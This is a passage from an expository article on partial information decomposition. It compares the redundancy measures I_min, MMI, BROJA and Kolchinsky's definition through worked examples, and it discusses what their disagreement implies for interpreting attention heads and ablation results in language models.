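# Competing definitions of partial information decomposition and what their disagreement means for interpretability

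## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a framework in information theory for dividing the information that several variables, the sources, carry about another variable, the target. Redundant information is available from each source on its own, unique information from only one source, and synergistic information only from the sources together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced the framework, and researchers have since applied it to neurons, genes, the climate and, more recently, the internals of language models.

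*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two letters. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, a recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can read it with both, so the letters are synergistic. If both letters hold the same plain text, they are redundant. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, still the standard account of information, gives the total information the two letters convey but has no separate terms for redundancy and synergy. Researchers have to add their own definition, and they have proposed at least 19, which can give different answers on the same data.

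The disagreement matters for interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work inside, because researchers want to know how information is spread over neurons, layers and attention heads (the units of a language model that move information between positions in a text). A common method is ablation, which means switching off one component and checking whether the model's behaviour suffers. Both redundancy and synergy can make the results misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes how switching off a primary component can activate a dormant backup, so that a list of important components drawn from the intact model is incomplete. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) identifies heads in the small language model GPT-2 that have little measurable effect when tested singly but contribute in pairs. Both findings concern interventions, whereas PID describes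 statistical dependence, and the two need not agree. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, use an extension of PID to rank heads from most redundant to most synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, would like PID to become the common standard, because "synergy" now refers to anything from interactions between heads to concepts that share the same neurons. They expect redundancy to make a network robust, and synergy to let it represent more with the same number of parts but make it more fragile.

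### Information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y. Mutual information is the reduction:

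I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is never negative, it is zero only for independent variables, and it comes out the same with X and Y exchanged.

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) uses a pair of linked coins as an example. Both land heads with probability 0.4, both land tails with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. Each coin on its own lands heads half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the second coin lands heads, the first has an 80% chance of heads, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it (Timme and Lapish print 0.73). The coins therefore share about 0.28 bits of information.

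With two sources X1 and X2 and a target Y, one can treat the pair of sources as a single variable, whose outcomes are the combinations of theirs, and compute the joint mutual information I(X1,X2;Y). Conditional mutual information, I(X1;Y|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2), is what X1 adds for someone who already has X2. The chain rule connects the two:

I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X2;Y) + I(X1;Y|X2).

Knowing a third variable can remove the information two others share. For example, if three fair coins always land the same way, any two of them share 1 bit, but once you have seen the third coin, you learn nothing new about the second from the first. Knowing a third variable can also create shared information where there was none, as in the XOR example below.

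### Pure cases

Let Y be a fair bit, and let the sources X1 and X2 both be copies of it. Each source provides 1 bit about Y, and so does the pair, because the second copy adds nothing to the first, so the 1 bit is redundant. If X2 is instead a constant, only X1 provides information about Y, and its 1 bit is unique.

The standard example of synergy is XOR (exclusive-or). The sources are two independent fair coin flips, and the target is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. *Bits and pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2021) explains the example using the odds on the target, which are even before either coin is seen. Learning that the first coin landed heads leaves two equally likely cases, heads-heads (target 0) and heads-tails (target 1), so the odds stay even. Seeing both coins determines the target, so the pair provides 1 bit of information about it, although each source alone provides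 0.

Most systems are mixtures, and the difficulty is to say how much of each kind they hold.

### Three equations and four unknowns

PID calls the parts atoms. With two sources there are four: redundancy R, the unique information U1 and U2, and synergy S. Gutknecht and colleagues get this number by asking of each atom whether it is part of what X1 provides, and whether it is part of what X2 provides. The answers yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no correspond to R, U1, U2 and S. All four belong to what the pair provides. If the whole is the sum of its atoms, then

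I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

Shannon's theory gives the left-hand sides, which leaves three equations in four unknowns. Fixing R, S or either unique atom determines the other three by subtraction. Starting from any solution, subtracting δ bits from each unique atom and adding δ bits to both redundancy and synergy leaves all three sums unchanged.

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2011) gives different decompositions for two example circuits that have the same mutual informations. In the first, the sources are independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. Griffith and Koch count 1 bit of unique information for each source, and no redundancy or synergy. In the second, each source holds a shared bit and a private bit, and the target consists of the shared bit and the XOR of the private ones. Here they count 1 bit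 of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. In both circuits, each source alone provides 1 bit about the target and the pair provides 2. Any rule that uses only these three numbers must give the two circuits the same atoms, so a definition that agrees with Griffith and Koch on both has to use more of the joint distribution.

### Co-information

One combination of atoms needs no further definition. Add the first two equations and subtract the third:

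I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y) = (2R + U1 + U2) − (R + U1 + U2 + S) = R − S.

The left-hand side is the co-information, C, which equals redundancy minus synergy under every two-source PID. It is therefore positive when redundancy is larger and negative when synergy is larger. Williams and Beer use the same quantity with the sign reversed, under the older name of interaction information.

By the chain rule, C is also I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2), the amount by which knowing X2 reduces what X1 can contribute. In terms of atoms, I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S. Conditional mutual information therefore runs together what a source adds by itself and what it adds only in combination, and cannot serve as a measure of unique information. A third way to write the same quantity is

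C = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y),

which has a useful consequence. If the sources are independent, the first term vanishes and C cannot be positive, so synergy is at least as large as redundancy under every definition.

For decades researchers used the sign of C to measure redundancy or synergy, but the two can cancel. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, object that a value of zero cannot distinguish a system with neither effect from one in which the two balance. Griffith and Koch's circuits are an example, since C is zero in both.

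### The admissible range

Suppose that no atom may be negative. This requirement, non-negativity, seems natural to anyone who thinks of an atom as an amount of information, and it narrows the choice of R considerably. Since U1 = I(X1;Y) − R and U2 = I(X2;Y) − R, redundancy can be no larger than what the weaker source provides. Since S = R − C, it can be no smaller than C, and it cannot be below zero either. Hence

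max(0, C) ≤ R ≤ min(I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)).

Conversely, every value of R between these limits gives four non-negative atoms. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) credit this observation to Goodwell and Kumar, and show in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* that the width of the range is the smallest of I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y), I(X1;Y|X2) and I(X2;Y|X1). The range therefore shrinks to a point exactly when one of the sources provides no information about the target by itself or adds none once the other is known. This is true of all the pure cases above, so any PID with non-negative atoms gets them right, which makes them poor tests of a definition.

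The AND gate is the smallest familiar system on which the choice matters. The sources are two independent fair bits, so each of the four input pairs has probability 1/4, and the target is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The target is thus 1 with probability 1/4, and its entropy is

(3/4) log2(4/3) + (1/4) log2(4) = 0.811 bits.

The two inputs together determine the output, so they provide all 0.811 bits. If one input is known to be 0, the output is certainly 0. If it is known to be 1, the output depends on the other input and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input alone provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits.

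Redundancy can then lie anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits. Synergy is always 0.189 bits larger, so it ranges from 0.189 bits, less than a quarter of the joint information, to 0.5 bits, more than three fifths of it. As redundancy rises, the unique information of each input falls from 0.311 bits to 0.

Griffith and Koch argued for the bottom of the range, reasoning that the inputs are independent and that sources with nothing in common cannot provide the same information. Harder and colleagues argued for the top, because on their account the gate itself can produce redundancy even when the inputs are uncorrelated. They call this mechanistic redundancy. Their view has some merit, since a 0 on either input is enough to determine the output, and both inputs have the same relation to it. Van Santen and colleagues regard both ends as defensible, because the three Shannon values don't show whether the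 0.311 bits from one input are the same content as the 0.311 bits from the other.

The table gives the Shannon values for all these systems, in bits, with the redundancy and synergy that non-negativity permits.

| System | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Co-information | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy and constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
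| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Target is the pair of independent bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Copied bit joined to XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| AND gate | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |

Not everyone accepts non-negativity. Some definitions allow negative atoms, and their redundancy can fall outside the range.

### Three sources and the redundancy lattice

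Adding a third source introduces new kinds of atom. Griffith and Koch give an example in which the target is the XOR of X1 and X2, and X3 is a copy of the target. The target's one bit is available from X3 alone and also from X1 and X2 together, so it is redundant between a single source and the synergy of the other two.

Co-information is little help in separating redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer computed its counterpart for three sources and a target on two systems and got +1 bit for both. In the first, which is pure synergy, the target is the parity of three independent bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even). In the second, which is pure redundancy, all three sources are copies of the target.

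Their own solution starts from a redundancy function, which takes any collection of groups of sources and returns the information about the target that every group in the collection provides. Write {1}{23} for the collection of two groups, source 1 by itself and sources 2 and 3 together. Not every collection is worth considering. Whatever source 1 provides, sources 1 and 2 together provide as well, so the redundancy of {1}{12} is just the information in {1}, and the larger group can go. For two sources this leaves four collections, {1}{2}, {1}, {2} and {12}, one for each atom. For three sources it leaves 18:

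- {1}{2}{3}
- {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {2}{3}
- {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}
- {1}, {2} and {3}
- {12}{13}{23}
- {12}{13}, {12}{23} and {13}{23}
- {12}, {13} and {23}
- {123}

These collections form a lattice, a partial order in which any two elements have a nearest common element above them and another below. One collection lies below another if every group in the upper one contains some group of the lower one. The bottom collection is {1}{2}{3}, the information that each source provides separately, and the top is {123}, all the information that the three provide together. The redundancy of any collection includes the redundancy of every collection below it.

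Each atom equals the redundancy at its point on the lattice minus all the atoms below it, so the calculation starts at the bottom. The atom at {1}{2}{3} is the redundancy of the three single sources, as nothing lies below it. The atom at {1}{2} is the redundancy of sources 1 and 2 minus that bottom atom, which leaves what sources 1 and 2 share and source 3 lacks. The points {1}{2}, {1}{3} and {1}{2}{3} lie below {1}{23}, and subtracting their atoms leaves the information available from source 1, or from sources 2 and 3 in combination, but from neither 2 nor 3 alone. In Griffith and Koch's example, the whole bit is at the corresponding point for source 3, {3}{12}. The information unique to source 1 is one step further up, and equals I(X1;Y) minus the atom at {1}{23} and the three atoms below that. This procedure, called Möbius inversion, yields exactly one set of atoms for any redundancy function.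 With two sources, it reproduces the three equations above.

So the whole problem comes down to choosing the redundancy function. The Williams and Beer axioms, which Harder and colleagues credit in their formal version to later work by Williams, put three conditions on it:

- Symmetry: the order of the groups makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single group is its mutual information with the target.
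- Monotonicity: adding a group to a collection never increases the redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new group contains one that is already there.

Together these axioms keep redundancy between zero and the information that the least informative group provides. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that symmetry, self-redundancy and the second half of monotonicity follow from the meaning of redundancy, which is the sum of the atoms that all the groups have in common. The first half of monotonicity is an additional requirement, which some later definitions violate.

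The axioms allow many different redundancy functions. For two sources, redundancy can be as low as max(0, C) or as high as the smaller of the two mutual informations, and both extremes satisfy every axiom. For the AND gate, these extremes are 0 and 0.311 bits.

The number of atoms also grows quickly with the number of sources. It is two less than a Dedekind number, which gives 4 atoms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Shannon's theory supplies only 2^n − 1 equations for n sources. With three sources, there are 7 equations for 18 atoms, 11 too few to determine them. With nine, there are 511 equations for about 2.9 × 10^41 atoms. That count was unknown until Jäkel (2023), in *A computation of the ninth Dedekind Number*, computed it using 5,311 hours of graphics-processor time. *Statistical Estimation of higher Dedekind Numbers* (2026) gives estimates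 for larger cases.

According to Riedl and Rosas, a full decomposition is practical only for fewer than six variables. A language model has hundreds of attention heads or more, so researchers usually analyze small subsets. PID has a longer record in neuroscience, where by far the most common analysis takes two input neurons and one target, according to *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* (Newman, Varley and colleagues, 2022). Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues likewise decompose the activity of attention heads pair by pair, then average over the pairs to get a score for each head.

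## Definitions that take the minimum: I_min and MMI

Williams and Beer completed their framework with a redundancy function, I_min. They defined redundancy as the least information that any source provides, and compared the sources separately for each outcome of the target because two sources can provide the same amount on average but inform about different outcomes.

The comparison needs a measure of what a source provides about a single outcome. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log2(1/p), so rare outcomes are more surprising. Specific information is the average reduction in the surprise of outcome y for someone who learns the value of X:

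I(Y=y; X) = Σ p(x|y) [log2(1/p(y)) − log2(1/p(y|x))],

where the sum runs over the values x and weights each by how often it accompanies y. Specific information is never negative, although single terms of the sum can be, and its average over all outcomes is the mutual information I(X;Y). I_min takes the smaller specific information at each outcome and then averages:

I_min = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y; X1), I(Y=y; X2)}.

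With more sources, or with groups of sources, the minimum runs over all of them.

### I_min on the AND gate

The output of the AND gate is 1 with probability 1/4, a surprise of 2 bits. When the output is 1, the first input must be 1. Given that input, the output is 1 with probability 1/2, so the surprise falls to 1 bit. The first input's specific information about an output of 1 is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

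The output is 0 with probability 3/4, a surprise of 0.415 bits. Three equally likely input pairs produce it, and in two of them the first input is 0. An input of 0 makes the output certain and removes all 0.415 bits. In the third pair the first input is 1, which lowers the probability of a 0 to 1/2 and raises its surprise to 1 bit, a change of −0.585 bits. The specific information is therefore

(2/3)(0.415) − (1/3)(0.585) = 0.0817 bits.

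By symmetry the second input has the same two values, so taking the minimum changes nothing, and

I_min = (1/4)(1) + (3/4)(0.0817) = 0.311 bits.

This is the top of the admissible range.

### The minimum inside or outside the average

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, swapped the two operations, averaging first and taking the minimum afterwards. The average of the specific information is the mutual information, so the result is simply

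MMI = min{I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)},

which now goes by the name of minimum mutual information. I_min can pick a different source at each outcome, whereas MMI picks the weaker source once. An average of minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, so I_min is never larger than MMI. The two are equal when one source is the less informative, or equally informative, at every outcome, as in the AND gate.

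I_min and MMI give different values in an example from Williams and Beer. The target has three equally likely outcomes. X1 is 1 only for outcome 2, and X2 is 1 only for outcome 1. The table gives the specific information in bits.

| Target | X1 | X2 | From X1 | From X2 | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
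| Average | | | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.585 |

I_min is 0.585 bits, which leaves 0.333 bits of unique information for each source and 0.333 bits of synergy. Williams and Beer interpret X1's unique information as its ability to determine whether outcome 2 occurred, and X2's as its ability to do the same for outcome 1. MMI uses only the average information each source provides about the target. These averages are equal, so MMI is 0.918 bits, with no unique information and 0.667 bits of synergy.

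MMI sets redundancy to the largest admissible value on every distribution, so the weaker source never has unique information. The stronger source's unique information is the difference between the two mutual informations, and the synergy is what the weaker source adds once the stronger is known. Van Santen and colleagues show that every non-negative PID gives the stronger source at least as much unique information as MMI does, so any unique information found under MMI is also present under the others. A finding of synergy under MMI may not hold under another non-negative PID, because none reports more synergy than MMI.

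Van Santen and colleagues also prove that MMI is the only non-negative PID whose redundancy is determined by the mutual information between each source and the target alone. They replace the weaker source with a faulty copy of the stronger one, which shows the stronger source's value some of the time and is blank otherwise. They choose how often it is blank so that the copy has exactly as much information about the target as the weaker source had. The copy adds nothing to the stronger source, so all its information must be redundant. Because both mutual informations are unchanged, a definition that uses only them must give the original system the same redundancy.

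### Barrett's result for Gaussian variables

Barrett (2014), in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, gave MMI its name and the best argument for using it. The argument applies when the sources and the target are jointly Gaussian, so that their correlations fully describe their dependence, and the target is a single number. Barrett proved that MMI is then the only non-negative PID whose redundancy depends only on how each source relates to the target, and not on how the sources relate to each other. I_min, the measure of Harder and colleagues, and BROJA, a definition that starts from unique information and is named after its five authors' initials, all meet this condition. All three therefore give the same results as MMI on such data, although they start from different ideas of redundancy.

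The proof can follow the argument about the faulty copy. Let r1 and r2 be the correlations of two one-dimensional sources, X1 and X2, with the target, where X1 is the weaker source. Consider a second Gaussian system with the same r1 and r2, but a correlation of r1/r2 between the sources. In that system X1 is only a noisy version of X2, so it adds no information about the target beyond what X2 provides, and all its information about the target is redundant. A definition that ignores the relation between the sources must give the same redundancy in the original system.

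For I_min there is also a direct check. If the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the specific information that a source with correlation r provides about the outcome y is

[r²y² − r² − ln(1 − r²)] / (2 ln 2) bits.

This grows with r² for every value of y, so the same source is weaker at every outcome. Taking the minimum before or after averaging therefore gives the same result.

MMI appeals to researchers with continuous recordings because they do not have to choose between several competing definitions and can calculate the atoms from correlations alone. Barrett thought it reasonable to apply the formula to any approximately Gaussian data, with recordings of brain activity as a main use. Some studies of artificial neural networks also use MMI. The software library dit's documentation, *Partial Information Decomposition*, calls the measure "crude" but correct for Gaussian variables.

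Barrett acknowledged as a drawback that MMI redundancy depends only on each source's mutual information with the target. If the sources' correlations with the target stay fixed, redundancy is the same whether the sources are independent or nearly identical. Barrett found the synergy more useful, since it grows with the strength of the weaker connection and disappears when the sources become copies of each other.

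### Two independent contributions to one signal

A small example shows what this means in practice. Let

Y = X1 + X2 + N,

where X1, X2 and the noise N are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. It is a special case of a system that Barrett analyzed. The mutual information between Gaussian variables is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the target's variance shrinks. The variance of Y is 3. Knowing one source reduces it to 2 and knowing both reduces it to 1, so

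I(X1;Y) = I(X2;Y) = ½ log2(3/2) = 0.292 bits

I(X1,X2;Y) = ½ log2(3) = 0.792 bits.

The table compares MMI with the bottom of the admissible range, in bits.

| | Redundancy | Unique to X1 | Unique to X2 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | 0.292 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bottom of the range | 0 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.208 |

X1 and X2 could be two components of a network that each add an independent contribution to one signal, which a later component reads. Someone who studied the mechanism would probably say that each component does something the other does not. At the bottom of the range, about three quarters of the information is unique. MMI classes none of the information as unique, 63% as synergy and the rest as redundancy. I_min and BROJA give the same answer, by Barrett's result. The proof shows why they find no unique information. Both sources have the same correlation with the target, so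 the comparison system is one in which the sources are the same variable. A definition based only on each source's relationship with the target cannot distinguish two independent contributions from two copies of one.

Even the bottom of the range has some synergy, although the sources' contributions only add up. Barrett traces this to the logarithm. Each source removes one unit of variance, whichever comes first, but reducing the variance from 3 to 2 gives 0.292 bits and reducing it from 2 to 1 gives 0.5 bits. If information were measured by the reduction in variance instead, two uncorrelated sources would together provide exactly the sum of what each provides alone. Barrett suggested that this might be the better measure for Gaussian variables, although, unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric. Because contributions that only add up can still produce synergy, high synergy between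 two components is not evidence that one changes what the other does.

How much the choice of definition matters here depends on the noise. If both sources enter with ten times the weight, so that Y = 10X1 + 10X2 + N, the pair provides 3.83 bits and each source alone only 0.50. Synergy then lies between 2.83 and 3.33 bits under every non-negative PID. With so little relative noise, the two sources together determine Y almost exactly, but either one alone leaves it largely uncertain. In the original example, the synergy under MMI is more than twice the minimum that a non-negative PID allows.

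### Where the agreement ends

Barrett's theorem requires the target to be a single number. Suppose that the two contributions arrive separately instead of being added, so that the target is the pair (X1 + N1, X2 + N2), again with independent variables of variance 1. Each source provides 0.5 bits, only about its own part of the target, and together they provide 1 bit. MMI still counts 0.5 bits as redundant and 0.5 as synergistic. I_min gives a redundancy of 0.27 bits, less than MMI, because the less informative source now varies from outcome to outcome. BROJA gives a redundancy of zero. The theorem's proof fails here because X1 and X2 depend on different parts of the target, so X1 cannot be a noisy version of X2.

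The claim that MMI is correct for Gaussian variables therefore needs this restriction, which dit's documentation omits. The restriction is serious for the study of networks, where the target is often a vector. For example, *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) takes the joint state of the whole next layer as the target.

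The agreement can also fail for non-Gaussian data. Stretching or compressing the scale of each Gaussian variable preserves the agreement, because this leaves all the mutual informations unchanged. But van Santen and colleagues warn that sorting the values into a few categories, as in questionnaire answers, does not preserve it. The theorem also does not cover definitions that take the relation between the sources into account. Barrett left open that such a definition might not follow the formula, and the dependency-based definition I_dep generally does not.

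### Amounts and content

The main objection to both measures is that they compare how much information the sources provide without checking whether it is the same information. Bertschinger and colleagues make this point about MMI and find a similar flaw in I_min. Harder and colleagues had already raised it against I_min, which counts a full bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent bits. I_min compares the sources outcome by outcome, but this helps only when they are informative about different outcomes. Two sources can reduce the surprise of the same outcome equally while ruling out different alternatives to it.

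I_min can also fall when the target becomes more detailed, whereas MMI cannot. Bertschinger and colleagues describe a system in which the target is 1 a third of the time, and both sources are then 1. When the target is 0, one source is 0 and the other is random, with each source equally likely to be the random one. Each source then gives weak evidence that the target is 0, and I_min is 0.459 bits. If the target also records which source was random, that source has no specific information in the cases with a 0. The minimum in those cases is therefore zero, and I_min drops to 0.333 bits, even though any information both sources carry about the original target is also information about the extended one. MMI rises from 0.459 to 0.667 bits, because mutual information cannot fall when the target gains detail. Liardi and colleagues name this behaviour and the copied bits as reasons why researchers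 kept the lattice of Williams and Beer but looked for another redundancy function.

Taking the minimum has the advantage of giving non-negative atoms for any number of sources. Williams and Beer proved this for I_min, and according to Bertschinger and colleagues the same proof works for MMI. By contrast, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reconsidering unique information* that no extension of BROJA to the full lattice keeps every atom non-negative. The minimum is also easy to compute. MMI needs one mutual information for each group of sources, and I_min needs one specific information for each group and outcome, while BROJA requires a numerical optimization.

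The guarantee that atoms are nonnegative and the objection to taking the minimum both come from the assumption that a smaller amount of information is always contained in a larger one. Under this assumption, we can draw the information from each group of sources as a bar that starts at zero, with a length equal to the amount. The redundancy of several groups is the stretch that all their bars cover, which is the length of the shortest bar. Each atom is the piece of a bar that remains after other pieces are removed, so its length cannot be negative.

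## BROJA and definitions based on decision problems

BROJA defines unique information by how useful a source is for making decisions. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) imagine someone who chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the value of the target. She can look at one source before choosing. X1 has unique information relative to X2 if, for some set of actions and rewards, her best expected reward is higher after seeing X1 than after seeing X2. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the idea as a challenge to a player called Alice, who must be able to prove it if her source has information that the other lacks.

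The three-outcome example from Williams and Beer illustrates the test. X1 is 1 only for outcome 2, and X2 is 1 only for outcome 1. Suppose the player earns 1 for correctly saying whether outcome 2 occurred. With X1 she is always right. With X2 she is certain only when X2 is 1, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise faces even odds, so she is right two thirds of the time. If she bets on outcome 1 instead, X2 is more useful. Each source therefore has unique information by this test, although MMI assigns none to either.

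### The fixed-pairs assumption

The most that a player can expect to earn with X1 is

Σ_x1 max_a Σ_y p(y) p(x1|y) u(y,a),

where u(y,a) is the reward for action a at outcome y. This contains the target's distribution p(y) and the probabilities p(x1|y), which together form the channel from the target to X1. It contains nothing about X2. Whether X1 beats X2 at a given decision therefore depends on the two channels and p(y), and not on how the sources relate to each other.

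Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that the amount of unique information should also depend only on the joint distribution of X1 and Y and the joint distribution of X2 and Y. This fixed-pairs assumption goes beyond the decision argument, which, as they acknowledge, shows whether a source has unique information but not how much.

If unique information depends only on the joint distributions of each source with the target, then so does redundancy, because R = I(X1;Y) − U1. Redundancy therefore meets the condition in Barrett's theorem. Synergy is the only atom that can also depend on the relation between the sources.

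### The optimisation

Consider every joint distribution Q of X1, X2 and Y that has the same two source-target pairs as the data. Under the assumption, R, U1 and U2 are the same for all of them, and only the synergy S_Q varies. For each Q,

I_Q(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S_Q.

If synergy cannot be negative, U1 can be no larger than the smallest value on the left. BROJA sets it to exactly that value:

U1 = min_Q I_Q(X1;Y|X2).

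The other atoms follow by subtraction:

R = I(X1;Y) − U1

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − min_Q I_Q(X1,X2;Y).

By the chain rule, the two minimised quantities differ only by I(X2;Y), which is the same for every Q, so any Q that minimises one also minimises the other. Such a Q also minimises I_Q(X2;Y|X1), so starting from the other source gives the same decomposition. All four atoms are non-negative.

Giving U1 its largest possible value amounts to assuming that at least one Q has no synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues defend this because synergy belongs to the joint dependence of all three variables, so the two pairs alone should never be enough to prove that it exists. Among definitions that satisfy the fixed-pairs assumption, only BROJA meets this condition. Any other such definition that is non-negative and changes continuously with the probabilities gives at least as much redundancy and synergy as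 BROJA, and at most as much unique information. MMI gives the maximum redundancy, so the values from all these definitions lie between those of BROJA and MMI. If BROJA and MMI agree on a system, the rest do too.

In the three-outcome example, the target determines both sources, so the only permitted Q is the distribution of the data. BROJA gives 0.667 bits of unique information to each source and no synergy. Its redundancy is 0.252 bits, less than half the I_min value. By the same reasoning, whenever the target is a copy of both sources, redundancy equals I(X1;X2), as the identity property requires. It is therefore zero for two independent bits, so BROJA avoids the main complaint against I_min.

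### The AND gate

When the output of the AND gate is 1, both inputs are 1, and Q has no freedom. When the output is 0, each input is 1 a third of the time, but the pairs leave open how often both are 1 together. In the real gate this never happens. Let α be the probability that Q gives to this impossible case. Keeping the pairs fixed then determines everything else:

| Inputs | Output | Probability under Q |
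|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 + α |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 − α |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 − α |
| 1, 1 | 0 | α |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Someone who sees both inputs is unsure of the output only when both are 1. This uncertainty grows with α, so the joint information falls from 0.811 bits at α = 0 to 0.467 at α = 1/8 and 0.311 at α = 1/4, the largest α possible. At α = 1/4 the two inputs are always equal, so neither adds anything to the other, and U1 = U2 = 0, R = 0.311 and S = 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits. This value of R is the top of the admissible range, and I_min and MMI give the same value.

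One can reach the same answer without the optimisation. The two inputs have identical channels, since each is always 1 when the output is 1, and is 1 a third of the time when the output is 0. Any strategy therefore works equally well with either input, so neither has an advantage in any decision. In terms of Q, identical channels mean that one permitted distribution makes X2 an exact copy of X1. Every non-negative definition that satisfies the fixed-pairs assumption must then treat all the information in each source as redundant, as with the two independent contributions to one Gaussian signal.

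### The Blackwell order

Source X1 ranks above source X2 in the Blackwell order if X1 serves at least as well in every decision about the target. David Blackwell proved in 1953 that this holds exactly when one can add noise to X1, without looking at the target, and obtain a variable with the same channel as X2. This makes it unnecessary to check every decision. The faulty copy in the argument about MMI ranks below its original because blanking the original some of the time is a way of adding noise.

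BROJA gives X2 no unique information exactly when X1 ranks above X2. If the minimum of I_Q(X2;Y|X1) is zero, then under some permitted Q, X2 depends on Y only through X1, which makes X2 a noisy version of X1. Conversely, if suitable noise exists, adding it to X1 produces a permitted Q under which I_Q(X2;Y|X1) is zero.

For many pairs of sources, neither ranks above the other. Both then have unique information, even if they provide the same number of bits.

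The order determines when unique information is zero but not how large it is otherwise. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the measure of Harder and colleagues gives zero unique information on exactly the same systems as BROJA, but the two measures can differ on other systems. In one example, the sources are two partly correlated dice, and the target is the first die plus a multiple of the second. For some multiples, BROJA gives less redundancy than the other measure, and Bertschinger and colleagues had no argument for which value was more intuitive.

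### Kolchinsky's redundancy

The intersection of several sets is the largest set that all of them contain, and their union is the smallest set that contains them all. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) applies these definitions to information by replacing sets with variables, size with I(Q;Y), and containment with the Blackwell order. Q is now a single variable, not a joint distribution. Redundancy is the largest I(Q;Y) of any Q that ranks below every source. Union information, which is all the information except synergy, is the smallest I(Q;Y) of any Q that ranks above every source. Both definitions work for any number of sources.

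Kolchinsky proves that, with two sources, the union information equals BROJA's R + U1 + U2, so both definitions give the same synergy. Their redundancies can differ because Kolchinsky's definition does not require the inclusion-exclusion rule, by which the size of a union is the sum of the two sizes minus the size of the intersection. Williams and Beer's equations include this rule, and without it the parts need not add up to the total information the sources provide about the target.

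When the target is the pair of linked coins, which share 0.28 bits, BROJA gives 0.28 bits of redundancy, plus 0.72 bits of unique information for each coin, for a total of 1.72 bits. Kolchinsky shows that the new redundancy for such a target is the amount of information that can be worked out with certainty from either source alone. This is zero here because each coin leaves some doubt about the other. Each coin then has 1 bit of unique information, so the parts sum to 2 bits although the pair provides only 1.72. If the coins always matched, redundancy would be 1 bit, but a mismatch once in a million throws would reduce it to zero.

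Kolchinsky accepts the mismatch in the sum, noting that the dimensions of vector spaces also violate inclusion-exclusion, and proposes allowing it as a way around the impossibility proofs for three or more sources. The jump is a bigger problem for anyone with noisy data. It cannot happen when the target is binary, and the measure is continuous for almost all distributions, but it can happen with near-copies of a detailed target, which researchers care about.

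With more sources, Kolchinsky's redundancy can give more sensible results than taking the minimum. Take four independent fair bits A, B, C and D, let the sources be (A,B), (A,C) and (A,D), and let the target be all three sources together. Kolchinsky's redundancy is 1 bit, the shared A, whereas I_min and MMI both give 2 bits. But Kolchinsky's redundancy is hard to calculate. The existing program lists every corner of the set of permitted solutions and picks the best, and Kolchinsky does not expect this to work for many sources or for sources with many values.

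### Targets with several dimensions

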